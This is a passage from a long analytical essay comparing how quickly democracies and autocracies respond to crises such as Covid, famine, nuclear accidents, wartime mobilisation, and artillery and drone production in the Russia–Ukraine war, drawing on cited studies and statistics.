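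Researchers disagree partly because they measure response time from different starting points. A country can confirm a case only if it tests for the disease. Suppose two countries each have ten infected people on 1 March and close their schools on 21 March. One confirms its tenth case on 3 March and the other on 18 March. If researchers count from the tenth confirmed case, the first country appears to take 18 days and the second three. By this measure, a government that tests little or hides its results will look faster than it was.

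Chiplunkar and Das also found that presidential and parliamentary democracies responded about equally fast. This is some evidence against the veto-player theory, although emergency powers often let ministers act without a new law. Elections mattered more. Democratic leaders who had won comfortably, or whose next election was further off, expanded testing and tracing more than other leaders.

### What Wuhan kept quiet

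None of these studies measures the delay that did the most harm, which came before most countries had any cases. On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a new illness resembling SARS. Four days later, the police made him sign a statement that he had spread false rumours. The Chinese authorities did not publicly confirm that the virus passed between people until 20 January, and they locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million, three days later.

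In *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats* (2020), the political scientist David Stasavage sees this combination of slow admission and fast lockdown as typical of autocracy, because centralised power lets a capable autocracy act decisively but also conceal a problem. China's top leaders had adopted a policy of "prevention and control" by 7 January, so they knew something was wrong about two weeks before the public did. In a democracy, Stasavage argues, news is hard to suppress, but dispersed power can make the response slow.

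Stasavage finds the same combination in much older emergencies. In 1012, a Song emperor responded to a drought in the Yangtze valley by sending farmers 30,000 bushels of a fast-ripening rice and officials to teach them how to grow it. In 862, a Tang emperor who also had the power to help instead kept requisitioning food from two starving provinces to feed his armies. In medieval England, where the king shared power with a parliament, the government could not hide the famine of 1315 but could do little to relieve it.

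Hiding the outbreak in Wuhan for weeks led to many more cases. Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* that acting one week earlier would have prevented 66% of China's cases up to the end of February, and acting three weeks earlier would have prevented 95%. Their model assumes that officials could have imposed the same measures when they knew of only a few dozen patients, which would be hard for any government.

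Open information doesn't guarantee a quick response. Americans could read about the outbreak every day by late January, but the federal health agency sent out faulty test kits in early February. Regulators did not let other laboratories start using their own tests without prior approval until 29 February. Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December. Stasavage notes that Taiwan and South Korea had learned from outbreaks of SARS and MERS and had invested in preparing for another one. That experience may explain their speed better than their elections do.

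Wuhan is also only one cover-up, and outsiders still don't know how much local officials hid from Beijing and how much Beijing hid from everyone else. The response may have been slow mainly because local officials kept information from the leadership, which is the information problem of autocracies, or because the leadership had the information and chose to wait.

### Counting the dead

The autocracies reported far lower Covid death rates than the democracies. *Authoritarian and democratic states* gives the reported rates in February 2023 as 7 deaths per 100,000 people in China, 323 in Britain and 339 in the United States. But governments decide which deaths to report as Covid deaths, so researchers prefer excess mortality, the number of deaths above the level expected from earlier years.

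Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data*, compared official deaths with *The Economist*'s estimates of excess mortality. Up to September 2021, the averages per 100,000 people were as follows, with the last row adding the first two:

| | 81 more autocratic countries | 91 more democratic countries |
|---|---|---|
| Reported Covid deaths | 39 | 116 |
| Estimated deaths not reported | 152 | 51 |
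| Implied total | 191 | 167 |

During the Covid-19 pandemic, autocracies reported a third as many deaths as democracies but probably had slightly more than democracies did. Knutsen and Kolvani found no clear overall link between democracy and excess deaths after controlling for income, age and other differences. But among countries with capable, impartial bureaucracies, they found fewer deaths in democracies than in autocracies.

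The excess-death figures are partly estimates, because many poor countries don't record all deaths even in normal years. For those countries, *The Economist* used a statistical model whose inputs included democracy ratings from V-Dem and Freedom House. The model could therefore have created some of the pattern that Knutsen and Kolvani found. *Association between democratic governance and excess mortality* also linked democracy to fewer excess deaths, but it covered only 78 countries.

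*Manipulation of information in times of crisis* (Karlinsky and Shayo, 2026) uses death records from 134 countries to conclude that about half of the governments misreported their Covid deaths. Together these countries reported 5.08 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, while the true number was about 12.47 million. Weak health systems explained less than half of the gap. Misreporting was worse where governments faced fewer constraints, but also where they faced an election during the pandemic. Elections can therefore motivate politicians to hide a problem as well as to solve it.

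Democracies also undercount deaths without anyone hiding them. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory summarises research suggesting that the United States failed to count up to 155,000 Covid deaths in 2020 and 2021, or about 16% of the total, mostly because people died outside hospital without being tested.

A government that misleads the public may still know the truth. In Russia, excess deaths in 2020 were 6.25 times the reported Covid deaths, according to the Policy Center for the New South's *Voice, Accountability, and the COVID-19 Death Count*. Researchers could calculate this because the Russian state had published its total deaths, so the government could have made the same calculation. False figures still slow a response because doctors, firms and families rely on them to make their own decisions.

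Narita and Sudo (2021) concluded in *The Curse of Democracy* that democracy caused more Covid deaths in 2020. Knutsen and Kolvani advise caution about such results because some rely on governments' own death counts. Even if governments counted honestly, death rates would be a poor measure of how quickly they responded, because deaths also depend on age, obesity, borders and luck.

### When a good policy stops working

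China's lockdowns worked very well against the original virus but much less well against Omicron, a far more contagious variant that reached China around the start of 2022. The government nevertheless kept its "zero-Covid" policy of stamping out every outbreak. That spring, it confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months. When the head of the World Health Organization called the policy unsustainable in May, censors removed his remarks from Chinese social media.

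China's zero-Covid policy then collapsed within weeks. The government eased some rules on 11 November 2022. On 24 November, a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese people blamed the city's long lockdown for hampering escape and rescue. Protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. On 7 December, the government dropped most compulsory testing and let people with mild cases stay at home. Winter was starting, and only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster.

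China's exit from zero COVID is a clear example of punctuated policy. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the following two months. The range is wide, from 0.71 to 4.43 million, because the estimate was based on obituaries at three universities and on internet searches. The central estimate is about 130 deaths per 100,000 people, well under half the official American rate for the whole pandemic. China's early speed probably saved a great many lives, but its late correction lost part of that gain.

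New Zealand had pursued a similar policy and corrected it much sooner. An outbreak of the Delta variant began in August 2021, and in October the prime minister announced that the country would move away from elimination. A new system took effect in December, when more than four-fifths of eligible people had had two vaccine doses. But Vietnam, a one-party state, also gave up zero-Covid that October, after lockdowns failed to contain Delta in Ho Chi Minh City, so autocracy alone can't explain why China waited another fourteen months. Xi Jinping's close association with the policy may have mattered more.

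Some democracies were slow to correct their mistakes, even after many people had died. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in November 2025 that locking down England a week earlier, on 16 March 2020, could have prevented about 23,000 deaths in the first wave. In September 2020, the government's scientific advisers put a short second lockdown at the top of their list of options. Ministers rejected it, and England did not lock down again until 5 November, 45 days after the advice. Ministers took longer over the second lockdown than the first, although by then they had seen what the virus could do. The inquiry reached its conclusions about five years after these decisions, too late to help in this pandemic, though they may help in the next.

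Public scrutiny can also come too late to prevent harm, even when it comes quickly. On 4 November 2020, the Danish government ordered farmers to kill all the country's mink, about 15 million animals, because a mutated form of the coronavirus had spread among them. Within days the government admitted that it had no legal power to order the killing of healthy herds outside the infected areas. The minister responsible resigned two weeks after the order, but by then farmers had killed most of the animals.

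Schmotz and Tansey found no tendency across countries for autocracies to keep restrictions longer, but their data end in June 2021, before the hardest decisions about zero-Covid. Luigi Curini, Gianmarco Daniele and Piero Stanig found another obstacle to correction, summarised in PoliSciData's *Countries Imitated COVID Tightening—But Not Reopenings*. Governments copied each other when they imposed restrictions but not when they lifted them, so each had to decide for itself when to reopen.

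### A famine the planners could not stop

The Great Leap Forward shows a much deadlier failure to correct a policy. In 1958, China's leaders forced farmers into huge communes and expected record harvests, but output fell. The famine of 1959–61 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people in the countryside.

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, showed that rural China as a whole had kept enough food to avoid a severe famine. They also found that death rates were higher in places that grew more food per person, but only in the famine years. They argue that this happened because the state decided in advance how much grain to take from each region, based on the expected harvest, and could not adjust when the harvest fell short.

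Suppose people need 100 units of grain each to stay healthy, and planners aim to leave everyone with 120. They expect a fertile region to grow 300 units per person, so they plan to take 180. They expect a poor region to grow 150, so they plan to take 30. If both harvests come in 20% below expectations and the planners still take the planned amounts, the fertile region grows 240 and keeps 60, while the poor region grows 120 and keeps 90. People go hungry in both regions, but far more die in the fertile one.

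The planners relied on fixed quotas partly because they could not trust local reports. Villages had reason to understate their harvests to keep more grain, and during the Great Leap ambitious officials greatly overstated them. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy at a party conference at Lushan in the summer of 1959. Mao Zedong purged him, and others learned to keep quiet. The party began a serious retreat from it only in late 1960, over a year later.

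Central planning and one-party rule came together in China, so we can't tell from the famine how much harm each did. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that democracies with a free press don't have famines, because no elected government could survive one. But a free press is much better at exposing a sudden disaster than at keeping attention on a slow one. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Sen pointed out that ordinary deprivation in democratic India caused as many extra deaths every eight years or so as China's famine had.

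### Two reactors

Nuclear accidents are closer to technology shocks, because the people in charge have to work out what a complicated machine is doing. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a reactor lost cooling water and partly melted at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. At Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, a reactor exploded at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986.

| Time after the accident | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl |
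|---|---|---|
| First public news | About 4½ hours, on local radio | About 68 hours, on Soviet television |
| First evacuation | About 56 hours, advice to pregnant women and young children nearby | About 37 hours, compulsory for the town of Pripyat |
| Official account of the cause | 7 months | 4 months |

The Soviet government admitted the Chernobyl accident only after instruments at a Swedish power station picked up the radiation. It also let the May Day parade go ahead in Kyiv, about 100 kilometres from the plant. Yet once it decided to evacuate Pripyat, it moved almost 50,000 people in a few hours. That evacuation came sooner after the accident than the Pennsylvania governor's evacuation advice did after Three Mile Island, but the danger in Pripyat was far greater, so the two response times aren't directly comparable.

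The Soviet explanation also came sooner, but it was misleading. In August 1986, Soviet officials told a meeting in Vienna that operators had broken the rules. But the reactor also had a serious design flaw. Its control rods could briefly increase the power when operators inserted them to shut it down. Engineers had seen this effect at a plant in Lithuania in 1983. An international advisory group shifted much of the blame to the design in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Soviet engineers had modified the remaining reactors of the same type years before this correction to the public record.

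After the American accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny criticised the operators' training, the plant's owner, the designers and the federal regulator. The regulator paused new operating licences for about a year and demanded better training and emergency plans. The industry set up its own safety institute before the end of 1979. But the commission also found that a valve like the one that failed in Pennsylvania had stuck at an Ohio plant eighteen months earlier, and that an engineer's warning about it had never reached the Pennsylvania operators. Both countries had ignored a warning from their own experts.

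One accident on each side can't establish a rule, and democracies have covered up nuclear accidents too. After a reactor caught fire at Windscale in northern England in 1957, Harold Macmillan's government banned the sale of local milk within days but kept the full official report secret for thirty years, because Macmillan feared that publishing it would endanger nuclear cooperation with the United States. Democracy may not help the public find out what went wrong when the technology is also a military secret.

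### Growth and the deaths of leaders

Economic statistics cover far more countries and years than any set of disasters. Governments that correct their mistakes late should have more volatile economies. Mobarak (2005), in *Democracy, Volatility, and Economic Development*, found that growth is steadier in more democratic countries. Besley and Kudamatsu (2008), in *Making Autocracy Work*, stressed how much autocracies vary, with some growing very fast and others failing badly.

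The true difference in growth volatility may be larger than the official one, because an autocracy that exaggerates its growth can also smooth the figures. But the political system may not be the only cause of the difference, since democracies tend to have more varied economies and many autocracies depend on oil, whose price swings whatever the government does. Steady growth can also be slow. Narita and Sudo conclude that democracy lowered growth between 2001 and 2020, mainly by reducing investment and trade. Their finding contradicts most research on the twentieth century.

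Lipscy (2018), in *Democracy and Financial Crisis*, found that democracies have had financial crises more often than autocracies. One likely reason is that democracies tend to put fewer restrictions on banks and capital flows.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, offered a cleaner test of how much depends on one person. Leaders usually lose power for reasons connected with the economy, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a change of leader. Jones and Olken therefore examined 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths is close to random. If leaders made no difference, growth should change no more around their deaths than at other times.

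Jones and Olken found that economic growth changed much more after a leader's death in autocracies, especially where the leader had faced few constraints, than in democracies, where they found no clear effect. This suggests that a bad policy in an autocracy can last as long as the ruler who favours it. China, for example, began to dismantle collective farming only after Mao's death in 1976. But growth got worse after some autocrats died and better after others, so a death can end a good policy as well as a bad one.

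The evidence on individual rulers is weaker. Easterly and Pennings (2020) argued in *Leader Value Added* that average growth during a leader's tenure is a very poor guide to the leader's contribution, because growth varies so much for other reasons. So Jones and Olken's result can show that autocrats affect growth on average, but not which of them corrected their mistakes.

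## Do democracies mobilise for war more slowly?

Governments usually have more time to prepare for a war than for a pandemic or a reactor accident, because armies take years to equip and neighbours can see some of the work. A government can therefore be slow to build up its forces in peacetime, or slow to turn people, money and industry over to a war that has already started. Democracies tend to spend less on their forces before a war, but once they are fighting they have often mobilised about as fast as autocracies.

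### Spending in peacetime

Brauner (2014), in *Military Spending and Democracy*, compared up to 112 countries between 1960 and 2000. Each extra point on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy), was associated with a 2% fall in military spending as a share of GDP. Brauner multiplies the 2% by 20 to get a 40% gap between the two extremes, but if the 2% compounds, the gap is nearer 33% (e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67). The gap shrinks to about 26% after adjusting for worldwide trends such as the end of the Cold War. In the more reliable figures, which start in 1988, the adjusted estimate could be due to chance.

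Causation could also run the other way, since generals with large budgets can block democracy. Brauner tried to rule this out by using each country's democracy score from the year before, which this year's military budget can't have changed. The results hardly changed. But budgets change slowly, as she concedes, so last year's score may still reflect the power of an army that was already large. She also ran a Granger test, which checks whether past changes in one thing help predict later changes in another. Changes in democracy helped predict changes in military spending (p = 0.02), but changes in spending did not help predict democracy (p = 0.33). This makes reverse causation less likely, though something else could still have changed both.

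In *Democracy's Third Wave and National Defense Spending*, Blum (2020) followed 110 countries from 1972 to 2013, while democracy spread through southern Europe, Latin America and the former communist bloc. He compared each country with itself over time, controlling for its wars, its earlier spending and worldwide trends. Becoming a democracy cut the military's share of GDP by about 10%, so a country that had been spending 4% would spend 3.6%.

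A country might democratise and shrink its army for the same hidden reason, so Blum used an instrumental variable, which should affect spending only through its effect on democracy. He chose the average level of democracy in the other countries of the same region a year earlier. Democracy tends to spread within regions, so this average helps predict whether a country will democratise, and the country's own generals have little influence over it. With the instrument, the estimated cut in spending rose to about 20%. The effect builds up over time because each year's budget starts from the last one. Blum puts the long-run cut at about 30% without the instrument and more than 50% with it.

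The method fails if neighbours affect the military budget directly, and in eastern Europe they probably did. Poland and Hungary became democracies just as the Soviet alliance that had demanded large armies from them collapsed. Blum replies that an autocracy has no special reason to feel safer among democracies. He also found no sign that spending cuts spread between neighbours after he accounted for worldwide trends. However, the result for one of his four democracy ratings is no longer significant when he lets the effect differ for eastern Europe or for Latin America. Democracy very probably lowers military spending, but the size of the effect is unknown.

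Higher spending also doesn't guarantee that an autocracy is better prepared for war, because some of the money goes to keeping officers loyal. The army protects an autocrat from his own people, but it may also be the greatest threat to him. *The Demand for Military Expenditure in Authoritarian Regimes* (Bove and Brauner, 2011) cites a count of 303 authoritarian rulers who lost power unconstitutionally between 1945 and 2002. Government insiders, including soldiers, removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed only 32. To keep officers loyal, rulers sometimes buy expensive weapons that the forces can't maintain. Bove and Brauner found that military regimes spend the most of any kind of autocracy, and that regimes built around one man spend the least. The gap between democracies and autocracies in readiness for a foreign war is therefore probably smaller than the gap in spending.

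### The Second World War

The Second World War is the best-measured case of mobilisation by several great powers at once. Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, gives military spending as a percentage of national income:

| Country | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 |
| Britain | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 |
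| Germany | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | – |
| Japan | 22 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 76 |
| Soviet Union | – | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 |

(The Soviet figures are at constant prices, because weapons became much cheaper there during the war while food became dearer.)

The 1939 column fits the peacetime studies. Germany and Japan were already spending more than a fifth of their national income on their forces, while the United States was spending 1%. But Britain's share passed Germany's in 1940, the first full year of the war, although Germany had been rearming heavily for years. The United States started much later, but its share then rose from 11% to 42% in two years.

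Harrison also calculates each country's largest rise in any two years. The Soviet Union comes first with 44 percentage points, followed by Japan with 43, Britain with 38, the United States with 31 or 32, Germany with 29 and Italy with 15. Autocracies had the two largest rises and the two smallest, with both democracies in between. Germany ranks low partly because it started early and had less left to convert.

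Military spending can rise as a share of national income just because the economy shrinks, and Soviet output fell by about a third between 1940 and 1942. Multiplying each percentage by Harrison's figure for the country's GDP roughly corrects for this. By this estimate, Soviet military spending grew about 2.4-fold between 1940 and 1942, British spending about fourfold between 1939 and 1941, and American spending about fivefold between 1941 and 1943, an increase larger than Germany's GDP.

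Aircraft show the same late American surge. These are Harrison's figures for combat aircraft, in thousands, for full years at war:

| Country | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | – | – | 24.9 | 54.1 | 74.1 |
| Britain | 8.6 | 13.2 | 17.7 | 21.2 | 22.7 |
| Germany | 6.6 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 19.3 | 34.1 |
| Japan | 2.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 13.4 | 21.0 |
| Soviet Union | – | – | 21.7 | 29.9 | 33.2 |

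Germany and the Soviet Union were the world's two largest producers of combat aircraft in 1939, making 29% and 26% of the great powers' total, according to a separate count in Broadberry and Harrison's *The Economics of the Second World War* (2020). Britain made 13% and the United States 7%.

America mobilised quickly in large part because the Depression had left factories and workers idle, and no enemy could bomb those factories. American GDP nearly doubled between 1938 and 1944. As the historian Adam Tooze explains in *Chartbook Newsletter 25*, the weapons came out of this extra output, and civilians gave up very little. A poorer democracy within range of German bombers could not have done the same.

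Britain and the United States had time to catch up partly because Soviet soldiers did most of the fighting against Germany, and because the Channel and two oceans kept German and Japanese armies away. France, also a democracy, had no sea between itself and Germany. It called up almost 5 million soldiers in September 1939, but Germany defeated it in six weeks the following spring.

### Autocracies that prepared early and late

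The Soviet Union began preparing before it faced any immediate threat. In 1928, Red Army intelligence predicted that the next war would require thousands of planes and tanks. Defence's share of national output rose from just over 1% that year to 8% in 1937 and 17% in 1940. Mark Harrison, in his chapter of Broadberry and Harrison, credits this early start with helping the country survive the German invasion of 1941, even though past wars suggested that such a poor economy would collapse.

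The early start also did great harm. Soviet factories built more than 25,000 combat aircraft between 1930 and 1940, but designs improved so quickly that many of these aircraft were obsolete when the war came. To remove possible traitors before the war, Stalin had about 1.3 million people arrested in 1937 and 1938, and his police shot half of them. The arrests disrupted planning and industry, and millions of Soviet soldiers still surrendered in 1941 and 1942. Stalin had also dismissed repeated warnings of the invasion, so it surprised the Soviet Union even though the country had prepared the longest.

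Historians disagree about how far Germany mobilised. American economists who had studied the effects of bombing argued after the war that Hitler had deliberately kept mobilisation low, because he expected short wars and wanted to protect living standards. Richard Overy rejects this in his chapter of Broadberry and Harrison. Military orders occupied 28% of Germany's manufacturing workers by May 1939. German consumption per head fell by a quarter between 1938 and 1942, about twice as much as in Britain.

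Despite this effort and a larger economy, Germany made fewer tanks, guns and aircraft than Britain in 1941. Overy blames bad organisation. The army preferred small specialist firms to mass production, and officers kept demanding changes to designs already in production. In his account, output rose later in the war mainly because factories used their resources better.

Tooze thinks Germany had fewer resources than people imagine. Its farming was so backward that more people worked on farms than served in the armed forces. He regards the "armaments miracle" of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister from 1942, largely as propaganda that later historians took too literally. Over the whole war, he argues, both Britain and Germany made about as many weapons as we would expect from their prewar industry.

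Overy better explains Germany's low output in 1941, because Germany had more steel, coal and aluminium than Britain. Tooze's argument is stronger for the war as a whole, since Germany eventually made far more aircraft than Britain. If Overy is right, Germany was a dictatorship that wasted an early start because nobody could make the armed forces accept mass production. Tooze's argument implies that Germany's political system mattered less than its agriculture. Both agree that Germany was trying hard to mobilise from the beginning, so its low output in 1940 and 1941 is not evidence that it was slow to decide.

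In 1942, the Soviet Union devoted 61% of its income to the war, while Japan and Italy, also autocracies, devoted 33% and 22%. Japan's government took tight control of the economy but reached a very high level of mobilisation only in 1944, just before the economy collapsed. Italy never devoted more than 23% of its income to the war. Harrison attributes both failures mainly to a lack of imported fuel and materials, which the Allied blockade cut off. In 1939, knowing that a country was an autocracy would have been little help in predicting how fast it would mobilise.

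### Borrowing for a long war

Wars cost more than governments can quickly raise in taxes, so the speed of mobilisation depends partly on who will lend to them. In *The Democratic Advantage* (2003), Schultz and Weingast argue that lenders trust a government more when they can punish it for not paying. An absolute monarch can cancel his debts and stay on the throne, but a government that answers to a parliament full of bondholders, or their voters, is likely to lose power if it defaults. This makes its promise to repay credible, so it can borrow more and pay less interest.

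Small differences in lenders' trust have a large effect on how much a government can borrow. Suppose lenders want an average return of 4% and expect to lose everything if the government defaults. If they see a 10% chance of default within a year, they will demand about 15.6% interest (1.04 ÷ 0.9). If they see a 1% chance, they will accept about 5.1%. A government that can afford £5 million a year in interest could borrow roughly £32 million in the first case and £99 million in the second. The classic example is Britain's wars with France between 1689 and 1815. France had more people and a larger economy, but Britain could usually borrow more cheaply.

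Later evidence is less favourable to the theory. Beaulieu, Cox and Saiegh (2012), in *Sovereign Debt and Regime Type*, note that historical studies generally support it, but studies of recent decades find that rating agencies give democracies no better ratings than similar autocracies. This may be partly because agencies mostly rate governments that can already borrow, which leaves out the autocracies that cannot. Ballard-Rosa, Mosley and Wellhausen (2024), in *Contingent Advantage*, found that limits on the executive and open policymaking help governments issue debt, but elections themselves do not. They also argue that investors pay more attention to domestic politics at some times than at others.

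A government that can borrow cheaply may choose not to. Carter and Palmer (2016), in *How the Piper is Paid*, found little evidence that democracies rely more on debt to pay for wars between states than dictatorships do. They found a clearer difference in civilian spending, which dictatorships cut more. Such cuts can free up money quickly because they require no lender or new tax, but a ruler can cut schools and pensions only so far. Credit matters more the longer a war lasts, so Schultz and Weingast's argument explains endurance better than speed of mobilisation.

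### Who wins wars?

Democracies seem to win more of their wars than autocracies do, which we might not expect if democracies mobilised too slowly. In *Powerful Pacifists* (1992), David Lake found that democracies had won about 80% of their wars since 1816, and autocracies just over 40%. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam reported a similar success rate of 76% for democracies in *Democracies at War* (2002). In their data, democracies won nearly all the wars they started and about two-thirds of those in which another country attacked them.

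Lake thought that democracies win because they take less from their citizens, grow richer and so have more to spend on a war. Reiter and Stam looked for evidence that democracies outproduce their enemies and found none. They argued instead that elected leaders expect to lose office if they lose a war, so they start only those they are likely to win. They also argued that soldiers from democracies fight better because they show more initiative and are better led.

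Michael Desch objected in *Democracy and Victory* (2002) that most of these wars were not fair tests. Many democratic victories came against much weaker enemies. In others, democracies fought beside autocracies that did much of the fighting, as the Soviet Union did against Germany. Democracies also tend to be rich, and rich countries have an advantage under any government. When Desch set aside the unfair contests, he had few wars left, and he found little evidence in them that democracy helped countries win.

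Lake, Reiter and Stam replied that discarding cases wastes information when statistical methods can adjust for strength and alliances. They had made these adjustments and still found that democracies had an advantage. Allies may also be part of how democracies win. Ajin Choi found that states do better in war when they have more democracies as partners, perhaps because democracies keep their promises to each other.

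In *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009), Alexander Downes challenged Reiter and Stam's analysis, which left out draws and counted every country as either a starter or a target, even if it joined a war halfway through. For example, a country that wins ten wars, loses two and draws eight has a success rate of 83% without the draws and 50% with them. When Downes included draws and put the late joiners in their own group, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. He also cited Vietnam, where President Lyndon Johnson escalated in 1965 despite serious doubts about winning, partly because he feared the political consequences of leaving. Reiter and Stam defended their coding and their conclusion that democracies win the wars they start.

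The dispute is hard to settle because so few wars have pitted evenly matched democracies and autocracies against each other. Settling it wouldn't tell us much about speed anyway. France mobilised quickly in 1939 and lost, while the United States mobilised late and won, as did Stalin's Soviet Union. A country can win because it is large, has strong allies or picks weak enemies. If elected leaders choose easier wars, their armies will also have less need to hurry.

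Scott Bennett and Stam found in *The Declining Advantages of Democracy* (1998) that democracies do best early in a war. After about eighteen months the advantage passes to autocracies, and democracies become more willing to settle for a draw. This seems to conflict with the theory that cheap credit helps democracies outlast their enemies. Voters may lose patience with a war while the government can still fund it.

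### Shells for Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both sides fired artillery shells far faster than factories could make them. Making shells needs little new technology, so it is a different test from adapting to drones on the battlefield. The comparison between Russia and the West is also uneven, because Russia was fighting the war while Western countries were supplying Ukraine.

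Russia expanded production much more. In February 2026, Estonia's foreign intelligence service estimated that Russian output had risen from about 400,000 rounds in 2021 to about 7 million in 2025. Only about half of the 2025 total were howitzer shells, and the rest were mortar bombs, tank rounds and rockets.

The United States was making about 14,000 standard 155 mm artillery shells a month before Russia invaded Ukraine. The army set a target of 100,000 a month by the end of 2025, but in the summer of 2025 it was making about 40,000 and had postponed the target to 2026. Part of the delay was political. President Biden asked Congress for more money in October 2023, some of it to expand shell production, and disagreements in the House of Representatives held it up until April 2024.

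In March 2023, European Union governments promised Ukraine a million shells within twelve months. They delivered just over half by the deadline and reached the million near the end of 2024. Governments spent weeks that spring arguing over whether joint orders could go to factories outside Europe, which France opposed. A law to help pay for new production lines followed in July, seventeen months after the invasion. Several governments had to agree before the money could be spent, and the delay is broadly what the theory of veto players predicts.

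European production grew quickly after that. The EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said in August 2025 that annual capacity would reach about 2 million shells by the end of the year, up from 300,000 in 2022. That same month, the arms maker Rheinmetall opened a large shell factory in northern Germany, about eighteen months after breaking ground. Output can be lower than capacity, however, and in 2024 journalists working with Radio Free Europe reported an industry estimate that Europe's real capacity was about a third of the official figure.

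If Europe did make 2 million shells a year and the United States continued to make 40,000 a month, together they would make about 2.5 million a year, compared with Russia's roughly 3.5 million howitzer shells. The gap was wider in early 2024, when NATO officials estimated that Russia was making about 3 million rounds a year and that the United States and Europe could make only about 1.2 million for Ukraine.

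Russia's lead doesn't show that its government saw the problem early. Vladimir Putin chose when to invade but expected a short war. He set up a council to coordinate military supply only in October 2022, eight months into the war. Russian troops complained of severe shell shortages that winter, and Moscow turned to North Korea for help. Ukraine's military intelligence chief said in July 2025 that North Korea was supplying 40% of Russia's ammunition.

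Russia did have spare capacity. It had kept old Soviet plants and stockpiles, and state-owned firms could add shifts without waiting for a profitable contract. Western governments had let their production lines shrink after the Cold War, partly because their armies expected to rely on aircraft. Private manufacturers then wanted long-term orders before they would build new lines.

A democracy can also keep spare capacity if it feels threatened enough. South Korea has faced a hostile neighbour since the 1950s, and it still had large stocks of 155 mm shells and factories making more. In 2023, it provided the United States with several hundred thousand of them, which let the United States send more of its own to Ukraine. According to *The Washington Post*, by the end of that year South Korea had indirectly supplied Ukraine with more shells than all European countries combined.

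## Has Ukraine or Russia adapted faster to drone warfare?

Drones are a better test of adaptation than shells, because both armies had to learn to use a new weapon as well as make it. Neither has consistently adapted faster. Ukraine learned more quickly in 2022, when soldiers and volunteers tried ideas without waiting for orders. Russia started slowly but became good at spreading successful ideas through a much larger force. Ukraine has suspended elections under martial law, so the comparison is between a more open system and a more closed one, and only loosely between democracy and autocracy.

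### How armies recover from surprise

*Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* (Wirtz, 2024) draws a theory from Handel's work on why surprise attacks succeed. In war, the enemy normally fights back. Surprise briefly removes that resistance, so even a weak attacker can do things that would be impossible against an alert enemy. Once the victim recovers, the stronger side's advantages count again.

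Wirtz applies the theory to attacks such as Hamas's raid on Israel in October 2023, but much the same should be true of new weapons. A weapon does the most damage before the enemy learns to counter it, so the side that invents it gains little from being first if it can make only a few.

Meir Finkel, an Israeli colonel, argued in *On Flexibility* (2011) that armies can't predict every surprise and should instead prepare to change quickly. According to a review of the book by Marcus (2014), Finkel grades armies by how well they recover from surprise. The best overcome it and devise a challenge of their own. Others stop the damage, weaker ones only reduce it, and the worst can't even reduce it.

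Finkel examined seven cases of armies surprised in war. Nazi Germany recovered from two surprises, a new Soviet tank and the metal strips that British bombers dropped to confuse radar. Israel recovered from two in 1973, when Arab armies used new anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles. Britain and France each did badly against German armour, as did the Soviet Union against guerrillas in Afghanistan. Democracies succeeded in two cases out of four and autocracies in two out of three. Seven hand-picked cases can't show which kind of government recovers better, but an army can evidently recover without a democratic government. Finkel puts more weight on whether junior commanders are free to improvise than on the type of government.

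Autocrats often have a reason to deny them that freedom. Talmadge (2015) describes in *The Dictator's Army* how a ruler who fears a coup promotes loyal officers over able ones, restricts realistic training, makes commanders ask permission before acting and discourages them from talking to one another. These practices, known as coup-proofing, make it harder for officers both to plot and to fight.

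A ruler can ease coup-proofing when he starts to fear defeat more than his own generals. Saddam Hussein kept tight control of Iraq's army early in its war with Iran. After serious losses in 1986, he gave some units better training and more freedom, and they fought much better in 1988.

### Measure and countermeasure

The table gives rough dates for the main exchanges of the drone war. Most come from wreckage, videos and official announcements, so they could easily be wrong by a few months.

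| New weapon or organisation | Who used it first | The other side's response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack drones | Ukraine, mid-2022 | Russia had large numbers by autumn 2023 | Over a year |
| Separate drone branch of the armed forces | Ukraine, February 2024 | Russia announced its own in mid-2025 | About 16 months |
| Fibre-optic drones | Russia, spring 2024 | Ukraine began using them widely in early 2025 | Almost a year |
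| Interceptor drones in large numbers | Ukraine, spring 2026 | Russia switched to many more jet-powered drones in June and July 2026 | About 3 months |
| Jet-powered drones in large numbers | Russia, June 2026 | Ukraine was stopping over three-quarters of them by early December | About 6 months |

The small attack drones are mostly first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into a target while watching video from the drone's camera. Ukrainian soldiers and hobbyists adapted them from racing drones. Russian volunteers copied the idea, and by late 2023 Ukrainian drone commanders complained that the Russians had several times as many. Ukraine then caught up. Its government reported making about 2.2 million drones of all types in 2024, and Vladimir Putin reported more than 1.5 million for Russia. The two governments may not have counted the same things, but Russia did not have an overwhelming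 lead in production.

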